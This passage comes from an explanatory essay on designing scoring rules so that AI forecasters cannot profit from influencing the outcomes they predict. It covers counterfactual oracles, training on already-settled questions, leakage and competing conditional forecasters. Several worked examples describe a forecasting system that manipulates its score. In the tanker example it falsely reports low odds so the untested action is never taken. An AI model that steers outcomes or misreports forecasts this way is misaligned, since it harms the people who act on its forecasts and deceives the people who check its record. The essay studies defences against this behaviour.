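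*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,284 people forecast things like oil prices and Covid-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, people scored against expert forecasters matched people scored against the outcome. On a second measure, which used the whole range of estimates, the people scored against experts did slightly but significantly worse. The experts made their forecasts separately, so participants couldn't sway them. Because the questions were short-range, the result doesn't show that the method works over years.

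Scoring people against one another can also backfire. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2014 experiment in which people who played a simple reporting game repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People on a fixed wage were more truthful. However, the game made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the fixed wage. The review also covers an attempt to test such methods for long-term forecasting, where participants' average error was larger than a random guesser's.

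### Has anyone tested recursive forecasting?

Arun reports no experiment, and there is no known test of the full method on a language model. The nearest results cover only parts of it. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used temporal-difference learning to make a reward model's grades for successive steps of reasoning more consistent. By combining these grades with checks on the final answers, they matched with 2,500 training examples the results that other methods got with about 50,000. This suggests that later estimates can be useful training targets for language models, but the task was reasoning, where there is no news to wait for and no reader to influence.

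Researchers have had more success training models directly on outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) does this with events that have already resolved, and reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same set-up. In one example, the model sees news only up to 15 January 2026 and must predict whether the American government will announce an end to certain tariffs on India before 1 March. The outcome is already on record, so the forecast can't change it.

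A serious alternative to the chain is to train a model on three-month questions by hiding the last three months of news and scoring its answers the same day. This works as long as the model hasn't already learned what happened. Requiem's problem might then never arise for three-month forecasts. A chain would still be useful where the past is a poor guide or too few cases have resolved, as with questions about AI systems more capable than any that exist.

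Developers could also use the same archives to test recursive forecasting easily. They could release old news to a model one month at a time, score each forecast against the one made a month later, and compare the first forecasts with those of a model trained directly on the outcomes. To find out whether training on this chain of forecasts also taught the model to steer outcomes, they would have to add simulated readers.

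## Can the scored prediction be separated from the one people use?

A chain of forecasts shortens the scoring window, but readers can still react to the figure being scored. A designer could instead keep the long window and score only answers that nobody reads, or only questions whose outcomes were settled before the system answered. Alternatively, people could ask what would happen under each action they might take, which makes their reaction part of the question. Each method gives up some usefulness, and which readers lose most depends on the method.

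### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is scored only on answers that people never see. Occasionally, at random, an answer is hidden, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle that was always shut down before anyone read its answer would be safe but useless, because it would have no incentive to give a good answer.

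Since the oracle gets nothing when people read its answer, only the hidden cases affect what it should say. In those cases the true probability doesn't depend on the stated one, so the oracle can't lower its penalty by making the outcome more certain. It does best by stating how likely a shortage is if nobody hears a forecast. This restores the guarantee of honesty, however long the scoring window is and however fast people react.

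Armstrong and O'Rourke tried separating the two with 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast was hidden. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

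Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle says 6, which is right for the hidden case. Once people read it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast *x* that stays correct after publication has to satisfy

*x* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*,

so 0.4*x* = 4.2 and *x* = 10.5. The oracle has no reason to say 10.5, because that figure would be wrong in every case that earns it a score.

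On the day of the refinery strike, a counterfactual oracle would make the same error as a system scored on fuel supplies, stating 37% when the true chance would turn out to be 51%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer assumes nobody reads it, so anyone who does read it knows that it describes a situation other than their own.

How much this matters depends on the reader. The 37% suits the supplier, but the courier firm needs the 51%. Here the firm would hire its vans with either figure, because they are worth the money whenever the chance is above 20%. On a milder day, though, the error could lead it to the wrong decision.

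If the city knew the response strength, it could correct the oracle's forecast itself. Dividing 37% by 1 − 0.386 gives 60%, the forecast that stays correct once published. The city could publish 60% and still score the oracle's 37% on hidden days, so the oracle would gain nothing by exaggerating. The hidden days would also help the city measure the response strength, because they are chosen at random.

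But the measurement would be very slow. If the city hides one forecast in twenty, it gets about 18 scored forecasts a year. On an ordinary day, publishing the oracle's forecast of 10% raises the chance of a shortage to about 14%. The city would need about 250 hidden days, or nearly 14 years, to have even a 50% chance of detecting that difference. Hiding every second forecast would cut this to about three years, but the courier and the supplier would go without a forecast half the time. Rubi and Johannes also warn that training on hidden answers can be slow and expensive and wastes some opportunities to learn.

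Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead. When people respond the way the drivers do, the range runs from the chance without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach. On the day of the strike, that is 37% to 60%. A rule set in advance determines both ends, so the oracle can't exploit a choice between fixed points. But a range can be less helpful than a number. On an ordinary day it would be 10% to 16%, which wouldn't tell a driver who should fill up only if the chance is above 13% whether to do so. The oracle would also have to estimate how people react to reports that nobody has published, and Heitzig leaves open how.

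### Looking for another forecast

When a forecast is hidden, people who need it will try to get it some other way. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask the same question again, perhaps in different words. If they read the second answer, they have a forecast after all, and the case no longer shows what happens without one. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a hidden question to a second oracle. The first oracle may predict that this will happen and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

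Suppose a newspaper runs its own counterfactual oracle, and drivers react as strongly to either forecast alone as to both. When the city hides its forecast, drivers still read the newspaper's. If the newspaper's forecast is 37%, the city's oracle should predict 51%. If the city's forecast is 51%, the newspaper's oracle should predict 57%, and so on until both predict 60%, the fixed point. They reach it even though each oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

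This is an improvement in the fuel example, because the prediction of 60% is correct once published. It is worrying in the bank example, where two oracles could converge on a 90% chance of a run as easily as on 10%. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind both asking counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices, and point out that hiding one oracle's answer makes little difference when there are several oracles.

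One option is to ask what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle. That world might be too different from ours for the answer to help, and no questions can be resolved there, so there would be no outcomes to train on. Rubi and Johannes suggest a more practical option, which is to imagine that a simpler oracle with fixed probabilities replaces the real one.

The city could do this by publishing a standing figure, say 50%, on strike days when it hides the oracle's forecast. Drivers would react to the 50%, and the chance of a shortage would be about 56%, so the oracle would score best by stating 56%. On days when people read that forecast, the true chance would be 58%, a gap of two percentage points instead of 14. The city would also always have a published forecast. This works only if the standing figure is roughly right, and readers may ignore a figure they know is a placeholder.

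### Training on questions that are already settled

Developers of forecasting systems based on language models usually don't need to hide predictions, because they train on events whose outcomes are already on record. The predictions can't change those outcomes, so the response strength is zero and squared error rewards honest predictions. Developers can also score thousands of predictions in an afternoon, compared with 18 a year for the counterfactual oracle.

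Researchers who test forecasting methods have to be careful about dates. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench. All the training questions had resolved before 1 March 2026. The tuning questions came out after that and resolved before 10 May, and the final test questions came out from 10 May onwards. For each question, the search tool returned only articles published before the question came out.

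On the test questions, a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an average squared error of 0.152, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to resolve contradictions between the forecaster's answers to related questions, which cut the error to 0.138. They describe the best forecasting systems of this general kind as competitive with expert human forecasters.

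*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) applies similar rules to company mergers. It groups deals by announcement date, with cutoffs at the end of January 2024 and January 2025. The model trains on the earliest group, the only one for which it receives outcomes and later analyses. Its sources exclude news feeds and the open web.

The main difficulty is that a model's training data may already contain the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on later news may recall the outcome, and its score will then understate the error it would make if it had to forecast without that news. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) distinguishes a model that avoids mentioning later events from one whose forecasts don't benefit from them, and finds that telling a model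 to ignore later information is no substitute for leaving that information out of its training.

*TEMPO* (2026) instead tries to train the model not to use information from after the cutoff. The model writes several answers to each question, and any leak of later information into them reduces how much their accuracy counts. If accuracy counted only when no answer contained a leak, a model that wrote eight answers with a 10% chance of a leak in each would get credit for accuracy on only 43% of questions. It would have to stop leaking before it could get credit on the rest.

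Leaks can also come from the material developers supply. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained models to match prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Eight of the 1,024 news summaries prepared for the models contained the target price or a figure close to it. These leaks make a system look more accurate than it is, but they don't reward it for steering outcomes.

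A single outcome is also a crude measure of a forecast's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may turn out right and a well-supported forecast may turn out wrong. Some developers therefore also reward models for meeting written criteria for good research, but a judge has to decide whether the criteria are met, which brings back the weaknesses of rewarding a judge's approval.

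*FutureWorld* (2026) is a borderline case. It trains models to predict outcomes that are still undecided, then rewards them once the outcomes are known. The models can't have memorized these outcomes, but their predictions could still influence them. The method is therefore safe from steering only if nobody acts on the predictions in the meantime. In effect, it would then be a counterfactual oracle that hides every prediction during training.

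### When people start reading the forecasts

*Future-as-Label* describes real-world outcomes as independent of the model. This is true of archived outcomes, but not once a city publishes the model's forecasts. We can't tell from past data whether the model will then start to use its influence. Even if it never does, its first forecasts will be inaccurate because it was trained on years when nobody published a forecast. On the day of the strike, it would forecast 37%, as the counterfactual oracle would.

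If the city adds such days to the archive and keeps retraining the system, its forecasts rise towards 60% in the same steps as the two oracles' forecasts. Each version learns only from outcomes that were settled before it existed, so none is rewarded for exaggerating. The forecasts eventually become accurate, but this takes many refinery strikes, and drivers' habits may change in the meantime.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation a rule. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may not use the results of its published forecasts to reward it or to choose between versions of it, so a city that renewed its contract with whichever supplier had the better live record would be breaking the rule. The results may enter the data for a later version, but only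 as ordinary observations.

When somebody asks a question, the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible answer. Separate code, which people can inspect, then decides what to publish. In the bank example, the predictor would find that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, and the code could follow a written rule to publish the least harmful one. If no forecast would come true, the code could publish the one with the smallest error. People would therefore choose between fixed points openly and in advance, instead of leaving the choice to whatever the predictor happened to learn.

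The proposal is still far from a working system. One essential step, sorting the training data into observed facts and claims, exists only as a list of requirements. The safety proof covers harms that would require many coordinated errors or very large errors, but not misuse or honest mistakes. The predictor would also have to predict how depositors react to forecasts that no newspaper has ever printed. Heitzig's proposal has the same gap.

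### Predicting only the past

Another option is to keep asking about the past after training, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers two ways to do this. People could ask only about the period between the model's latest training data and its construction. The training data doesn't cover that period, and the model's answers can't change what happened then. Or people could include recent data and ask about a past that differs from the real one, such as a world where powerful AI systems are unlikely to exist and researchers have many years to work on a problem.

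The purpose is to get research out of the model, not warnings. A prediction of what imaginary researchers would have discovered could be valuable today, but a forecast of whether the city's stations ran dry last night wouldn't help a courier firm this evening. The version with an altered past could produce much more research, but it depends on the model setting aside what it knows really happened, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggests that models do this badly.

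The model has to represent itself as outside the past it is predicting, or its predictions may assume that its answers can still influence events. It might also treat its own existence as a fixed fact and predict only pasts that lead to somebody building it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore suggests that people will probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems, which would also prevent several oracles from predicting one another.

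### Asking what each action would bring

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what happens if someone takes a stated action. The fuel supplier might learn at noon that the chance of a shortage is 40% if it does nothing and 10% if it sends an extra tanker. It needs both figures to work out whether the tanker is worth £500, and a plain forecast would give it only one. Conditional forecasts suit altering uses well because they estimate how the reader's action would change the outcome.

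Conditional forecasts can also be correct when no plain forecast can. In the social distancing example, every published forecast of a Covid-19 outbreak proved wrong because policy makers reacted to it. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast, such as "many cases without distancing, few with it", solves this because it is right whichever option policy makers choose. They mention that forecasters in an earlier study of Germany and Poland dealt with the same problem by predicting only a short way ahead, before new measures could have much effect. A conditional forecast can cover a longer period.

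The condition has to cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can affect which, this is the only case in which a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist. The tanker question doesn't cover every route, because drivers who read "40% if no tanker comes" may still rush to the pumps. A safer question would be how likely a shortage is if no tanker comes and 5,000 extra drivers fill up, but the supplier doesn't control the drivers and may not know how many to expect. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that assuming every route is covered may be hard to justify in practice.

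In a smaller example from Hudson, a professor asks a forecaster which restaurant to choose for lunch, but not what to order. The forecaster could still influence the order by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which might lead the professor to order something cheap. Adding such details to the question creates an enormous number of possible actions, but Hudson shows that the professor could still find the best one efficiently by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list. A thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

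### How a forecaster can sway the choice

Conditional forecasts give a system another way to influence its score, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, and its numbers also fit the fuel supplier. Suppose that on a very bad day the stations have a 50% chance of having enough fuel for the evening if a tanker comes and a 25% chance if it doesn't. A shortage costs the supplier £5,000, so sending a £500 tanker reduces shortage costs by £1,250 on average.

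If the system reports both figures honestly, the supplier sends the tanker and the system's expected penalty is 0.25. But the system could falsely report that the stations have a 20% chance with the tanker, while still reporting the honest 25% without it. The supplier then keeps the tanker at the depot. That outcome is easier to predict, so the system's expected penalty falls to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The lie costs the supplier £750 on average, yet the system's record looks excellent, because the 25% was correct and nobody can check the 20% when the tanker was never sent.

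A different scoring rule won't fix this if the reader takes the action with the best forecast. In that case, according to the earlier result that Hudson tries to overcome, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honesty from a single forecaster. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports the same weakness in markets where traders forecast the results of several possible actions.

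The older remedy is for the reader to choose at random some of the time, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested against an outcome. The less often an action is chosen, the more its forecast has to count when it is. If the supplier took the worse-looking action one time in forty, the forecast for that action would count forty times as much when it did. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes two drawbacks: the reader must sometimes choose an action that looks worse, and making such choices rarer makes rewards vary wildly and large losses possible. Few people would agree to take a disastrous action even one time in a thousand to keep a forecaster honest.

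A counterfactual oracle can use the hidden cases for this. *Contest* suggests asking the oracle which AI safety team to fund, after promising that if its answer stays hidden, the funder will pick two teams at random and compare them a year later. The city could likewise decide by coin toss on hidden days whether the tanker goes, so that the forecast can't influence the choice on any day that earns a score. On days when the tanker would be worth £1,000 to the supplier, hiding one forecast in twenty means forgoing the tanker one time in forty, which costs the supplier an average of £25 a day.

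As another remedy, Boeken and colleagues discuss paying the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the reader. The forecaster then wants the reader to choose the best action. This payment alone doesn't require accurate probabilities, so they add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the best action and the next best, or the forecaster might again prefer a more predictable action. If the tanker is worth £750, the bonus has to be less than £750.

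Rewarding a system for good outcomes could work well for a fuel supplier that knows its costs. But if the system is a powerful AI, this gives up much of the appeal of having it only make predictions. People wanted a system that only predicts partly because they couldn't specify everything they value, and rewarding good outcomes requires that specification.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. With two forecasters and squared error, each forecaster's reward is the other's penalty minus its own, so the rewards add up to zero. Steering the supplier towards a more predictable action lowers both penalties by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains.

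In the tanker example, suppose forecaster B is honest and forecaster A gives the stations only a 20% chance with the tanker. In Hudson's simplest version, the supplier believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so it believes B's 50% and sends the tanker. A's forecast is 30 percentage points off, and A loses to B by 0.3², or 0.09, on average. If A instead claimed that the stations had a 70% chance without a tanker, the supplier would believe that and send nothing, and A would lose by 0.45², or about 0.20.

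If both gave the tanker 20%, neither would have an advantage, but B could earn 0.09 by switching to the honest figure, so a shared lie isn't an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the reader takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be somewhat wrong, because nobody checks them. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to come about by accident.

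A similar calculation suggests that competition could help with the plain noon forecast. Suppose the city publishes the average of two forecasts on the day of the strike. Each forecaster's expected penalty is its squared error plus the uncertainty of the event. Subtracting one penalty from the other cancels the uncertainty, leaving only the difference in their squared errors. If B says 60% and A says 77%, the published average is about 68% and the true chance is about 63%. A is much further from the true chance than B, so A loses, and both do best by saying 60%. Competition doesn't help with the bank, where both forecasters could agree on any of the three fixed points.

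Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If A understood what would happen without a tanker and B didn't, A would beat B by more when the supplier didn't send one, so A might have a reason to discourage the supplier from sending one. Buying a second forecaster that knows as much as the first may also be expensive, unless both are versions of the same model.

Hudson's experiments partly address this, using a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models learn how their predictions affected the decision-maker's choice. A model trained alone became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When a model competed against a copy of itself, its accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept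 rising.

In another version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to get two different predictions from it, so that the competitors disagreed as though they had different information. This didn't make them dishonest, and it removed manipulation from a model that had already learned it, faster and more completely than taking away the reward for manipulating did. The results held with other scoring rules and with more than two competitors. But the probabilities were all invented, and Hudson names tests on real-world data as the next step.

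### What each method removes and what it keeps

With any of these methods, a published forecast can still lead people to empty the filling stations. The methods remove the system's reward for causing that, and they leave readers with different information.

| Method | Remaining reward for steering | What the published figure describes | Main loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | None, unless people find another forecast | An evening when nobody reads the forecast | Some days have no forecast, and learning is slow |
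| Settled questions | None in training | An evening like those in the archive | Early forecasts miss readers' reactions |
| Conditional forecasts from one system | Swaying which action people choose | The result of each action | Forecasts for untaken actions may be false |
| Conditional forecasts from competing systems | None if the systems are equally well informed | The result of each action | The city needs a well-matched second system |

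Hidden answers give the strongest guarantee because the score never depends on what readers do. However, a city that issues one forecast a day would wait years for enough scores. Settled questions require by far the fewest resources and already work well. They suit outcomes that few readers can affect, and training a system before anyone relies on it. Their protection lasts only as long as nobody trains or selects the system on live results.

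Conditional forecasts remain the most useful kind for a reader who wants to change the outcome, and competition removes the main reason to distrust them. They can also help people who only want to prepare, once somebody has announced what will be done. Suppose the supplier reads that a tanker would cut the chance of a shortage from 40% to 10%, and announces at ten past twelve that one is on its way. The courier firm can use the 10% figure and save the £200 it would have spent on vans. A driver who sees the same figure has no reason to fill up, since the detour is worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage is above 13%.
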